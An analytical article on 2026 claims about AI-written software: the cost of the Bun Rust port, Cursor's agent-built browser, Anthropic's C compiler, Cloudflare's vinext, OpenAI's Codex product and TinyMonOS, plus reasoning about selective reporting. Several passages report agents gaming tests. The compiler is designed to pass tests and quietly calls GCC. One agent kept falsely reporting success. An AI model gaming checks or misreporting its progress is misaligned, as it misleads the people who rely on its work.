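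- **Staff.** At a salary of $165,000 a year, Sumner's 11 days cost well under $10,000. The five people who signed the August announcement would have cost about $220,000 between the merge and the release, but most of them would presumably have been working on Bun anyway.
- **Failed attempts.** The total presumably includes the false starts during the 11 days. A company planning its own port also has to allow for the chance that the whole thing fails. If half of such projects failed after spending the full amount, each success would cost $330,000.
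- **Work after the merge.** Sumner says his figures are "pre-merge". They therefore exclude the repair of the 19 regressions, 11 rounds of security review and the fuzzing that has run ever since.

Lockwood tried to account for the last of these. He asked readers to imagine that the rewrite was still costing $10,000 a day in late July, which would bring the spending close to $800,000. His arithmetic is roughly right, since the 74 days from the merge to his post would cost $740,000 at that rate, or $905,000 with the original bill.

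The assumed rate is much weaker. Lockwood's $10,000 a day isn't absurd, since the port averaged $15,000 a day and he saw that Claude and Anthropic's staff were making more and more commits, but he had no bills to base it on. He also counts all spending after the merge as a cost of the rewrite, including spending on new features and repairs to old bugs. The team was already using Claude on Bun before the port and would have kept paying for that if Bun had stayed in Zig. If a quarter of Lockwood's daily figure was due to the rewrite, the total by late July was about $350,000.

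Whether any of these totals is a saving depends on what the job would cost by hand. Sumner estimates that it would take three engineers a year. Gergely says a software engineer at a mid-tier American company earns a base salary of about $165,000, which would bring the cost of the human rewrite to about $495,000. With bonuses, shares and benefits, each engineer might cost an employer $300,000, for a total of $900,000.

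| Cost of the AI port | Saving at $165,000 per engineer | Saving at $300,000 per engineer |
|---|---|---|
| $165,000 (tokens before the merge) | $330,000 | $735,000 |
| $350,000 (plus a quarter of Lockwood's rate) | $145,000 | $550,000 |
| $800,000 (Lockwood's estimate) | −$305,000 | $100,000 |

The last row is unfair to the AI port because it includes months of later repairs for the port but none for the rewrite by hand. Engineers translating half a million lines by hand would also introduce regressions that someone would have to find and fix. Rewrites by hand also tend to overrun. Gergely describes a typical one that is estimated at nine months and takes between 18 months and over two years. If Sumner's three engineers had needed two years, they would have cost $990,000 at the lower salary, and the port would have been cheaper even by Lockwood's estimate.

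Sumner's estimate of a year seems low, if anything, though it has no published basis and he has an interest in making the alternative look expensive. Three people working 250 days would each have to translate about 714 lines of Zig a day and get the result to compile and pass the tests. That is a demanding pace even for someone who knows the code well.

Comparing the cost with salaries also leaves out the value of speed. Gergely quotes Hashimoto as calling $165,000 "an incredible deal", because no engineer or group of engineers hired for that amount could have done the work in 11 days. That is surely true, and would be even if the tokens had cost several times as much. Speed is worth less to a company that can wait a year.

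### Compared with what?

Sumner undermines the comparison with a human rewrite when he writes "We never would've done that" and calls doing nothing and fixing bugs forever the realistic alternative. If so, Anthropic spent at least $165,000 worth of tokens that it would not otherwise have spent, instead of saving $330,000. A more reliable Bun could easily be worth the expense, since Claude Code depends on Bun and a Claude Code outage would be expensive.

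The team had already started adding types to its Zig code to track memory ownership, so leaving the code as it was wasn't quite the alternative to the rewrite. AkitaOnRails argues that a thorough restructuring in Zig might have brought some of the same benefits, though he concedes that this would also have been a rewrite. As he says, nobody knows which would have been cheaper.

Someone who wants to know how much labour AI can replace should still compare the port with a human rewrite, even one that nobody would have paid for. A company deciding whether to port its own software should compare the port with what it would otherwise do, which is often to keep using the old program.

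Measuring how much of the benefit came from Rust would require spending the same $165,000 on having the same agents improve the Zig code. They could have hunted for leaks, added the ownership types and reduced the use of comptime, and users would not have had to wait for code in a new language to become stable. The 92 issues fixed in 1.3.14 suggest that the agents would have found plenty to fix. Sumner would reply that bugs fixed one at a time keep coming back in new code, whereas Rust's compiler stops many of them from being written.

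That is a prediction about future bugs, so neither the July benchmarks nor the bill can test it. A better test would count the new memory faults that users report in each release, excluding those in the C and C++ libraries, and compare the rate with that of the Zig releases. The count would need to allow for the amount of new code in each release, because agents now add code much faster than the team did when Bun was written in Zig.

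## What happened when outsiders checked other announcements?

The Bun port's team released more evidence than most. Four announcements from January and February 2026 came with less. Outsiders could not compile one of the projects when it appeared, and they could not look at another at all.

### Cursor's browser

Cursor sells a code editor with AI agents built in. In a 14 January post about running hundreds of agents on a single project, it said it had tested the system by "building a web browser from scratch". The agents had written over a million lines of code in about a week. As embedding-shapes pointed out, Cursor never wrote that the browser worked. It showed a video, said that browsers are extremely difficult to build, and claimed "real progress on ambitious projects".

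Michael Truell, the chief executive, went further on social media, writing "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor." According to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, an extract from a report in The Register, he said the browser had three million lines of code and a "from-scratch" rendering engine, the part that turns a page's code into a picture. Goldman reports over 6 million views. Truell added that the browser "kind of works", but The Decoder credited the agents with a working browser in the headline of *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems*.

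The company described a test without giving the result, while its chief executive, Truell, described a finished product. Someone who read only Truell's posts would have expected to download the code and open a web page with it.

Two days after Cursor's announcement, embedding-shapes tried to compile the code. The newest version failed with 34 errors, and each of the previous 100 commits also failed to compile. The automatic checks were failing too, but the agents' changes had been merged anyway. Cursor had not provided build instructions or named a version that worked.

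This was a fair test of what Cursor had published, but it is weaker evidence for embedding-shapes's suspicion that the browser had never compiled. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agents made about 1,000 commits an hour at their peak. At that rate, 100 commits cover six minutes of a project that had nearly 30,000 commits. The agents also compared screenshots of the browser's output with reference images, which they could not have done unless the browser sometimes ran.

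Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer behind the project, had deliberately allowed broken commits. When he required every commit to be correct, one typo could hold up the whole system, because many agents would try to fix the same error and overwrite each other's repairs. He got more done by letting small errors in and relying on other agents to fix them soon after. He concedes that such a system needs a final pass to clean up the code before release. Cursor evidently invited readers to explore the code without making that pass.

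Lin answered critics on Hacker News under the name wilsonzlin. He called the repository a "live incubator for the harness" and added a newer version of the code that fixed the build. On 19 January, Willison (2026) reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he had followed the new instructions and got a working browser window. It showed the Google home page and his own blog legibly but with obvious mistakes, such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. He took the mistakes as a sign that the agents had not just wrapped an existing engine, which would have drawn the pages properly.

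That largely settled whether the browser existed, but not whether agents had built it without help. Another forum user asked Lin whether an agent or a person had fixed the build. Someone found that Cursor's agent had been involved in at least one of the repairs. embedding-shapes found that the commits around the repairs came from several user names, one of them the default for someone logging in to a rented Amazon server. A default user name is weak evidence, but Cursor could easily have cleared this up by publishing the repair logs.

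### How much was "from scratch"?

Truell listed six parts of the rendering engine that he said were written from scratch. The browser's list of dependencies, the existing components it includes, complicated his claim, and Lin and others explained the details.

| Part on Truell's list | Existing code involved |
|---|---|
| HTML parsing | Servo, an established browser engine, split the HTML into its pieces |
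| CSS cascade (deciding which style rules apply) | Servo's code matched rules to parts of the page |
| Layout | Taffy, a layout library, handled two common layout methods |
| Text shaping (choosing and placing letter forms) | HarfBuzz, which other browsers use |
| Painting | Skia, a graphics library that other browsers use |
| JavaScript engine | A copy of Lin's own earlier parser, which the agents were extending |

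Wilson Lin demonstrated FastRender with JavaScript switched off. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview published on 23 January, reports that an agent had disabled it because the JavaScript engine was unfinished. Another agent had added QuickJS, an existing engine, so that it would not have to wait. In the demonstration Lin loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, and all three were usable but slow.

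Lin agreed with critics that the agents could have written some of these components themselves, and blamed his instructions for not saying which dependencies to avoid. He proposed counting a browser as "from scratch" if it uses only libraries that other major browsers also use. This standard would allow HarfBuzz and Skia but not Taffy, which he began to remove. The standard is sensible, but he proposed it after the announcement, and hardly any readers of Truell's post would have guessed that "from-scratch" meant this.

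Some critics went too far the other way and called the browser a wrapper around Servo. In a reply to wilsonzlin, a commenter called polyglotfacto, who describes himself as a browser expert, agreed that the agents had done more than connect dependencies and had not copied an existing design. But he thought their design was "uniquely bad", ignored the web's specifications and could never grow into a real engine. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, told The Register that it was impressive the browser worked at all, but that Servo and Ladybird, another independent browser, did much more with about a million lines of code each.

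### A research project, and a smaller browser

Lin says the browser was always an experiment. He began it in November as a personal project to see what new models could do, and chose a browser because its specifications are public and anyone can see how well it works. When Cursor took over the project, the aim became finding out how to make large numbers of agents work together.

He reports several failures. A single model lost track of the task and kept reporting success. When 20 agents coordinated through a shared file, they waited so long for access to it that they did only as much work as one to three agents would have. A design with one lead agent broke down because the lead had too many jobs, and it sometimes paused or did not hand out work. In the design that lasted, planners divide the work, other planners under them handle large parts, and each worker completes one task in its own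 copy of the code. About 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak.

Cursor's original post already presented the browser as a test of the system. That eases the natural suspicion that the company called the project research only after someone found it didn't work, as companies often do. The failures Lin describes are also specific enough to be useful to anyone attempting the same thing. The claim that there was no human help applies only within a run. By Lin's account, nobody could steer a run once it had started, but he rewrote the instructions between runs, including after the first version's design proved unsuitable for a full browser.

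Cursor's browser may not have needed thousands of agents. A programmer called embedding-shapes, who uses coding agents every day and was annoyed by the hype rather than the technology, built a rival in three days with a single agent. It had 20,000 lines of Rust, about an eightieth of Cursor's total by then. It used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw images and text. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) opened his blog in it and found that the layout, colours and icons were right but one picture was missing.

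The forum commenter Imustaskforhelp quotes embedding-shapes as concluding that if one person with one agent can match hundreds of agents running for weeks, adding agents is a less promising way to scale up than Cursor had suggested. The comparison isn't quite fair, because embedding-shapes steered the agent throughout, while Lin was testing what agents could do without steering. Lin's agents were also attempting more, including a JavaScript engine. But the small browser shows that drawing a recognisable web page, the part of Cursor's demonstration that impressed people most, did not require hundreds of agents or a million lines of code.

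It was presumably far cheaper too. Imustaskforhelp puts Cursor's spending at $5 million. That figure is hearsay, but Cursor wrote that its agents produced trillions of tokens, and even at $1 per million tokens, each trillion would cost $1 million.

### Anthropic's C compiler

On 5 February, three weeks after Cursor's post, Carlini announced his compiler. 16 agents had written it over nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions. It could build Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as databases, a video converter and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites he tried, including one that GCC's developers designed to break compilers.

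Unlike Truell, Carlini put the bad news in the announcement itself:

- The compiler had no reliable linker or assembler, the tool that turns its output into machine code. The demonstration video used GCC's.
- On x86 processors, which most PCs use, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode. The compiler's code for this stage came to over 60 KB, and Linux allows 32 KB, so the compiler called GCC instead. Carlini writes that Claude "simply cheats here".
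- It could build many projects but not all, and was not ready to replace a real compiler.
- Its output was slow, and its own Rust code was well below an expert's standard.

He had tried hard to fix several of these faults but had not fully succeeded, and he took this as a sign that the project was close to the limit of what the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do.

GCC therefore did part of the finished compiler's work, and it was also the reference the agents checked their compiler against. This limits what we can learn from the project about building new software. Carlini's agents were stuck on the Linux kernel until they could compare their compiler with GCC, and a team that invents a programming language has no established compiler to use that way.

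The public argument was mostly about how to describe the achievement. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* collects some of the reactions. One person noted how often Carlini had to step in. Others objected that the model had trained on the kind of code it was reproducing. Steve Sinofsky responded to the popular comparison between Claude's two weeks and GCC's 37 years by pointing out that GCC already worked in 1987 and that its developers spent the following decades keeping up with new processors and new versions of the language.

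The best-qualified reviewer was Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system and the Swift language. He read the code and published his review, *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), on 18 February. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes him calling the compiler "a competent textbook implementation", of the kind a strong undergraduate team might write early in a project. Lattner thought that alone was remarkable. skybrian, in a forum post on *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes him calling it a milestone because the AI had kept a system of many connected parts coherent.

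Lattner's main criticism was that several design choices seemed to aim at passing tests rather than at solving the general problem. Carlini had predicted something like this when he wrote that the tests must be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. Held-out tests are meant to catch this failure, and because Carlini had published the code, anyone could check for it by compiling a program that the agents had never seen.

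### What the compiler's testers measured

In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran compiled a program that simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The output was correct in every case. The program ran 2.76 times slower than GCC's optimised version, but 12% faster than GCC's unoptimised version. Carlini had written that the compiler's best output was slower than GCC's unoptimised output, so on this program it did better than he had claimed.

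harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* describes a harder test, using the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. The compiler needed 2.3 times as much memory as GCC on the kernel, and the build then failed at the linking stage. A summary on another site, also called *CCC vs GCC* (2026), explains that the compiler had processed every C file in the kernel, but some of the notes that tell the linker where to fill in addresses were wrong. This fits Carlini's warning about the last stages of the process, and it also shows how much depended on that warning. Someone who had read only that the compiler "can build Linux" would have been surprised.

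SQLite compiled correctly, but its operations ran between 737 and 158,000 times slower than with GCC. According to the summary, the cause was register spilling. A processor holds the values it is working on in a small number of registers, and a compiler that manages them badly produces code that keeps moving values out to slower memory and back.

Spilling probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. It slows most code only modestly, and Gnanasekaran's program slowed by less than a factor of three even though the compiler produced 3.3 times as many instructions for it. A database that runs 158,000 times slower is probably doing far more work than it should, such as searching a whole table instead of using an index. If so, the compiler may have a bug that changes how SQLite runs queries without changing the results, which would be a more serious problem than slow code.

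The hardware site Chips and Cheese tested a broader set of programs in April and published the results in a heavily sarcastic article, *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*. According to *Claude's C Compiler makes a mess of benchmarks*, a summary of the test, programs from a standard industry benchmark often ran more than 70% slower than when compiled with GCC, and one crashed on an Arm processor. The crash matters more than the slowdown, because anyone using a compiler that sometimes produces broken programs has to recheck everything it compiles.

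These results differ too much for any one of them to represent the compiler's speed. Together they support Carlini's description quite well: the compiler gets a lot of real code right, but it is slow and nobody should rely on it.

The project improved somewhat after the announcement. A later version of its README, in a copy titled *Claude's C Compiler*, lists a built-in assembler and linker. It also reports that the PostgreSQL database passes all 237 of its regression tests when compiled without GCC's help, though this is the project's own claim. Development had stopped by the summer.

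### Cloudflare's vinext

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects websites. In February it announced vinext, a rebuild of the web framework Next.js that AI had done in about a week. Cloudflare labelled vinext highly experimental, but several of its customers were already using it in production.

Within days, people had found several critical security holes, according to *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, a blog post by a developer at the database company RavenDB. Some were exact copies of holes that the developers of Next.js had already fixed. Cloudflare paid rewards to the people who reported them. The blogger calls the claim of a one-week rebuild "a lie", arguing that the software was not ready for use after a week.

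That is too harsh if Cloudflare meant only that the code took a week to write, as the "experimental" label suggests. The security holes are more serious. A close port of the current Next.js code should have kept its security fixes, as the Bun port kept years of fixes from the Zig version. A rebuild that follows a framework's documented behaviour can lose them, because documentation describes features but seldom mentions the attacks that past fixes block. The model may also have learned from old copies of Next.js that still had the holes. In either case, tests of ordinary features would pass.

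Developers can guard against this with fairly little effort. Next.js's past security holes are public, so a team rebuilding it could turn each one into a test before releasing anything. The copied holes suggest Cloudflare had not done this thoroughly.

The label was accurate, but it protected only the people who acted on it. Visitors to a customer's website would not have known that the site ran on experimental software. The blogger argues more broadly that code gains most of its value from review and years of use, and that an agent can produce neither in a week. He says the same of Carlini's compiler and guesses that turning it into a dependable product would cost about as much as writing one by hand, but he gives no figures. The Bun port took 98 days to go from merge to stable release, which supports his point about time better than his point about cost.

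### OpenAI's unnamed product

OpenAI made the most ambitious claim about daily use. In *Harness engineering*, published on 11 February, Lopopolo (2026) described a product with about a million lines of code, all written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Three engineers, later seven, had directed the work since late August 2025. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product, some of them daily, and a few people outside the company were testing an early version. Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

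He doesn't name the product or say what it does. OpenAI has not released the code, so readers can't build it, count its lines, read its history or run its tests. They can check little beyond whether the figures agree with each other.

Lopopolo's figures are consistent with each other. Lopopolo reports roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, at an average of 3.5 per engineer per working day, which comes to about 430 engineer-days of work. Five months contain about 107 working days, so the team must have averaged about four engineers, which is plausible for a team that grew from three to seven.

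The estimate of a tenth of the time would then mean about 4,300 days by hand, or 17 years of one engineer's work. Writing a million lines in that time would require 233 lines a day, which is fast, though the million includes documentation and internal tools as well as the product. But people would probably have written a much shorter program. Cursor's browser was 80 times as long as embedding-shapes's without doing 80 times as much. If a human team could have built OpenAI's product in 200,000 lines, the AI saved far less time than if the team had needed a million, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it could have.

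Readers have reasons to believe much of Lopopolo's account. He admits that early progress was slower than expected, that the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what he calls "AI slop", and that nobody knows how such a code base will hold up over years. He also warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment in tools and rules. The post is mostly practical advice that readers can try on their own projects, such as giving agents a short index to the documentation instead of a 1,000-page manual.

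However, some of the details Lopopolo gives make the product harder to judge. People may review changes but don't have to, and agents handle most reviews. The team merges changes with few mandatory checks, and often reruns a test that fails intermittently instead of investigating it. He argues that this makes sense when corrections take little effort. That may well be true for an internal tool, but its users all work for the company or agreed to test an early version, so they would put up with faults that paying customers would not. He gives no count of bugs or outages.

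Even the claim of "0 lines of manually-written code" has a small exception. Codex generated the initial structure with the help of "a small set of existing templates", and Lopopolo doesn't say who wrote them.

### TinyMonOS

By the autumn, at least one announcement came with far better records. In November, *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) described a small operating system that Claude had written in July, along with the assembler, compiler and linker that build it. Monperrus, a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, published the code, its history and the full transcript of the session, including every prompt, every command Claude ran and every result.

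The transcript shows how much Monperrus did. Claude Sonnet 5, working as a single agent, had the operating system running 35 minutes after he approved its plan. The tools took another 6.2 hours of agent activity, spread over several days. Monperrus typed 28 prompts, half of them three words or fewer, such as "go" or "proceed". He also answered eight multiple-choice questions, nearly always with the option Claude recommended. His main technical contribution was to question the need for one planned tool, which turned out to be unnecessary.

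He wanted the system to owe nothing to a compiler written by people. But Claude's compiler was itself a C program, so something had to compile it the first time. The solution is a standard technique called bootstrapping:

1. GCC compiles the source code of Claude's compiler. The result is Stage 1.
2. Stage 1 compiles the same source code. The result is Stage 2.
3. Stage 2 compiles the same source code again. The result is Stage 3.

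Stages 1 and 2 contain different machine instructions because GCC compiled Stage 1 and Claude's compiler compiled Stage 2. But both come from the same source code, so if both are correct, they produce identical output. Stage 2 should therefore match Stage 3 byte for byte, and it did. After that, the system no longer needed GCC.

A match doesn't prove that the compiler is correct, because it could mishandle something its own source code never uses and still reproduce itself perfectly. Monperrus therefore puts more weight on a test that starts the whole operating system, types commands and compares the response with the expected text. In one run, the test typed `build` and the screen showed `uild`. The compiler had treated the code for the backspace key as the letter b, so every b a user typed deleted a character.

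Of the 113 defects in the system that appear in the transcript, 45 produced no error message. Some defects also hid each other. Claude had written both the compiler and its tests, and the compiler got the position of items in a list wrong. It made the same mistake when writing and when reading, so the tests passed until a program had to read a list that Linux had written.

Only 59 of the 113 defects appear in commit messages. Claude found and fixed the other 54 between commits, so anyone reading only the commit history would have missed almost half of them. The critics of Cursor's browser and the analysts of the Bun port had to work mainly from such public histories. AI agents compiled the list of defects from the transcript, and Monperrus checked only a sample by hand, so the exact numbers may be off.

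TinyMonOS is much smaller than the other projects, with fewer than 12,000 lines for the operating system and its tools. It does one thing at a time, runs in an emulator and can't store a file larger than 4 KB. Monperrus also wanted to install the compiler inside TinyMonOS, but he dropped the idea after Claude explained that the system has no way to load such a program, so the compiler runs on Linux. He reports all this himself, and adds that a single session shows such a project is possible but doesn't show how often it would succeed.

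Claims about operating systems need this sort of detail. Monperrus mentions a post from June titled "Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes". That kernel is more advanced than his in several ways, and later work got it to run real Windows programs. But Claude's first version had no file system and no way for a user to type a command.

### The projects compared

Carlini's and Monperrus's announcements held up best, largely because both described the limits of their projects before anyone else could find them. Cursor's claim to have built a browser from scratch did not hold up under inspection, but the company had run a real experiment in coordinating agents.

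Public code and real use don't necessarily go together. OpenAI reports hundreds of users for a product that outsiders can't examine. Nobody needs TinyMonOS, but anyone can examine every step of the project. The last column of the table matters only for software that people are supposed to depend on. Carlini and Lin were testing what agents could do and had their answers when the agents stopped, so abandoning the code doesn't count against them unless someone presents it as a product.

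| Project | Public code | Builds | Outside tests | Real use | Continued maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun's Rust port | Yes | Yes | Known leak gone; faster start-up; some regressions | Claude Code, Prisma, Trigger.dev | Regular releases |
| Cursor's browser | Yes | Not when announced; yes five days later | Pages legible, with glitches and no JavaScript | None intended | No commits for months by July |
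| Anthropic's C compiler | Yes | Yes | Mostly correct output; slow code; one failed Linux build | None intended | No commits for months by July |
| Cloudflare's vinext | Yes | Yes | Critical security holes within days | Several customers | Unclear |
| OpenAI's product | No | Outsiders can't check | Open only to invited testers | Hundreds of employees, according to OpenAI | Active in February, according to OpenAI |
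| TinyMonOS | Yes, with full transcript | Yes, according to Monperrus | Anyone can rerun his tests | None; a demonstration | Unclear |

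## What can be inferred from the motive to publicise?

Anthropic sells the model that ported Bun. It also owns Bun and uses it to run Claude Code. When Anthropic announced the purchase in December 2025, it said the aim was to speed up Claude Code, which had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue the month before.

Anthropic gains as a seller if customers believe that Claude can port a huge program in 11 days, however good the result is, but it also uses Bun and loses if the port is bad. The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house, the runtime powering Claude Code’s $1B ARR* notes that Claude Code reaches millions of people as a Bun executable, so a serious fault in Bun would damage the product that the publicity helps to sell.

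Sumner has an employer to please and a reputation to protect, but he also had an ordinary engineer's motive. He writes that he was "tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes in Bun". Lockwood focuses more on investors and advises caution whenever a claim supports a company's large valuation.

### The suspicions in May

People suspected a marketing exercise before the code compiled. In the forum thread *Bun is being ported from Zig to Rust*, the commenter wg0 predicted that the port would at least make "good marketing material" for non-technical executives, who would press their engineers to use more AI.

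Anthropic used the Bun port in its marketing. Two weeks after the merge, it launched dynamic workflows with Bun as the main example. TestingCatalog's *Anthropic launches dynamic workflows for Claude Code* (2026) gives the launch date as 28 May. In its migration guide, Anthropic invites readers to reconsider migrations they have been putting off, and the page links to its sales team. Anthropic also gave Sumner a session about the rewrite at its developer conference in Tokyo.

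Other commenters suspected that the team had prepared the port long before May, perhaps as part of its pitch to Anthropic during the acquisition. They pointed out that Bun's Zig code already contained smart pointers, types that track when the program can free memory. The porting guide matched these with Rust types almost one for one.

*Make bun.webcore.Blob smaller and ref-counted* (taylordotfish, 2025) added two files of the pointer code in September 2025, over two months before Anthropic announced the acquisition. The change made Bun count how many parts of the program were using a Blob, an object that holds raw data, and free it when the count reached zero. taylordotfish explained that C++ code could then pass a Blob to Zig without the JavaScript engine destroying it in the meantime.

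That is a good reason to write such code in a program that mixes Zig, C++ and JavaScript. A team planning to leave Zig might have written it, but so might a team trying to make Zig safer. Sumner confirms in his July post that the pointers were "Rust-inspired", and says they were part of the plan to stay with Zig. One commenter in the discussion later agreed that such pointers are fairly standard.

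The porting guide also made people suspicious. Doolpa's *Bun Begins AI-Assisted Port from Zig to Rust* (2026) reports that the guide was already 576 lines long when Sumner committed it on 4 May. Some readers thought its rules were so specific that they must have come from many failed attempts at translation.

The guide's length is weak evidence of months of secret work, because Claude wrote it. At the peak speed Sumner reports for the port, 1,300 lines a minute, Claude could write 576 lines in less than half a minute. The specific rules are harder to explain, but Claude could read the whole code base, and Sumner had five years' experience with it and three hours to discuss it. That seems enough to produce a detailed guide without months of work.

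Sumner mentions one piece of preparation outside the 11 days, his attempt to untangle the dependencies between Bun's parts immediately before the port. He doesn't say how long it took.

### What the commit history can rule out

A commit history alone is not a reliable record of when code was written. Each commit's date comes from the computer that made it, and anyone can change it. Even an accurate date shows only when someone saved the code, which may be long after they wrote it. On the afternoon of 4 May, about 252,000 lines arrived in three commits within an hour. Someone uploading a finished port in pieces could have produced much the same history.

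The next ten days are much harder to explain that way. The code had about 16,000 compiler errors, then 972 failing test files, then 23, and CI tested it in 135 builds. michaellady counted 49 commits that reversed earlier ones. To pass off an old port as a new one, the team would have had to break it in thousands of places and repair it in public, which would have taken about as much effort as doing the port. Outsiders were also watching, since Doolpa described a branch with about 774,000 added lines on 4 May and forum users were arguing about it the next day.

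The public history can't rule out a private rehearsal. Someone could have translated a hundred files in April, kept the lessons and deleted the code, and the history would look the same. Even the start date depends on Sumner's word, because he says the port began on 3 May but his chart of commits begins at 7 a.m. on 4 May. The history also doesn't record every prompt or how many hours people spent watching the agents. Monperrus published that kind of information for TinyMonOS, but Anthropic has not published it for Bun.

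The team also made the history harder to find. It merged the port as a single commit, so the main branch shows none of the 5,512 commits that michaellady counted on the port's own branch. Just before the merge, it deleted its working notes, including an audit of 26 differences in behaviour between the Zig and Rust versions, four of them rated high. michaellady thinks the team should have kept such lists and crossed off each item as it was fixed. The criticism is fair, but files deleted from a public repository can be recovered from its history, and he recovered these within two days, so the deletion is weak evidence that the team meant to hide them.

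A rehearsal would affect the claims about time and cost, but not the claim that the port works. There would be nothing wrong with rehearsing, since Krieger discarded two complete runs of his own port and Anthropic's guide recommends throwing away the trial translations. But if Sumner did something similar and left it out, 11 days and $165,000 won't be enough for a company attempting a comparable port.

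### Why motive doesn't settle the question

Evidence supports a claim when it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds you started with by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a company publicises 95% of its real successes and 90% of its hollow ones. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so a reader who thought a success was 50% likely to be real should move to about 51% after seeing it announced. Critics are right that the company makes such announcements to sell its model, but that motive is almost no evidence for or against its claims about the software.

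The ratio is not always so close to 1. If a company publishes its source code with the announcement, outsiders can check the claim, and a false one could embarrass the company. It may therefore hold back more of its hollow results. If it would publicise only half of them, the same reader should move to about 66%, so the publicity itself is mild evidence that the result is real.

An actual check can do much better. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Out of 100 such claims, half of them true, the check would pass 45 true ones and 10 false ones:

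P(claim is true, given that the check succeeded) = 45 ÷ (45 + 10) ≈ 82%

If the check failed, the reader's confidence should fall to 11%, since 5 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones would fail. Passing a second check of the same quality would raise confidence from 82% to about 95%, if that check could catch different mistakes. A second person running Bun's own test suite adds little, because both runs would miss the same mistakes.

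Motive can still affect a reader's initial confidence in an announcement. Someone who thinks AI companies usually exaggerate might start at 10%, and one successful check would then raise their confidence only to 33%. Starting low is reasonable, but they should not lower their confidence again for each new press release.

The best checks are very hard to fake. Willison checked whether Anthropic had shipped the port by looking inside Claude Code, where he found the names of 563 Rust files. If Anthropic hadn't shipped it, someone would have had to plant those names in a program that millions of people use, in case a blogger looked. Even 1% seems too high for the chance of that. If the chance of finding the names was 90% with the port and 1% without it, a reader who began at 50% should now be about 99% sure that Claude Code contains the port. The file names are almost no evidence about the 11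 days or the $165,000.

Anthropic shipped the Rust version of Bun in Claude Code in June, three weeks before Sumner's post, although it could have publicised the port and kept the Zig version in its own product. Claude Code earned far more than any blog post about Bun could, so the company had a strong commercial reason not to put a bad runtime in it. Its decision to ship the Rust version is therefore useful evidence of the port's quality.

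### Where incentives bias the record

Although a motive to publicise is weak evidence about one project, it can badly distort the set of projects that the public hears about. Suppose a company attempts 20 ambitious ports, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The company will probably have something impressive to announce, and the announcement can be true in every detail. But a reader who hears only about the success can't tell whether the method works 10% or 90% of the time. If each attempt cost $165,000 and 10% succeeded, the average cost of a success would be $1.65 million, well above the estimates for rewriting Bun by hand.

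The same goes for the ten packages that Anthropic's developers migrated in a month. Ten successes would be very good news for other companies if there were 11 attempts, but not if there were 100.

This problem affects the Bun port less than most announcements. People found the branch while the code didn't compile and Sumner expected to throw it away, so they would have seen the attempt fail if it had. They still don't know how many similar attempts Anthropic's staff made in private.

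A company can also choose flattering measures. Sumner's July post counts 128 bugs that still occur in version 1.3.14 but not in the new version. It doesn't separate bugs fixed by the port from those fixed in the eight weeks of work that followed, and it leaves out compile time. Anthropic's guide makes a more flattering comparison than Sumner does. It says, without a source, that a million-line migration traditionally costs $3 million to $4 million over four years, while Sumner estimated that Bun's would have taken three engineers one year.

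Writers can easily leave out some of the resources a project used without intending to mislead. The guide gives 27 million tokens for "the main portion" of Krieger's port but no figure for the rest. Readers can't tell whether that figure includes the two discarded runs and the four nights of testing.

Timing is harder to interpret. Dynamic workflows launched so soon after the merge that the timing looks planned, though a company with a new feature and a fresh example of it would naturally present them together. Sumner's full account appeared in July, the same month that *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gives for the release of Fable 5. According to Willison, Sumner had been promising the post since 9 May. Kelley suspects it took so long because the team was shrinking the program to make Rust look better. All of these explanations are plausible, and the dates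 alone don't show which are right.

Short posts often make stronger claims than long ones, as Truell's posts about Cursor's browser did, but Anthropic's launch announcement was an exception. Anthropic wrote that 99.8% of the tests passed and that the port was "not yet in production". If that figure applied to the Debian run, about 120 tests failed, but Sumner reports no failures. Nobody seems to have explained the difference, though the launch announcement gave the less flattering figure. TestingCatalog's summary mentions "rigorous test suite validation" but leaves out both the percentage and the warning.

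The July guide is closer to the usual pattern. It says the new code base is "measurably better" and gives the 19% reduction in program size as an example, but omits Sumner's explanation that much of the reduction came from later work.

### Research on selective reporting

There seems to be no study of how many AI-built software projects companies abandon without announcing them. Researchers have studied a similar problem in benchmarks, where developers can choose which scores to publish.

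The clearest evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. The site let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then submitted several versions of their own to the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical, because chance makes some scores higher than others and the company publishes the highest.

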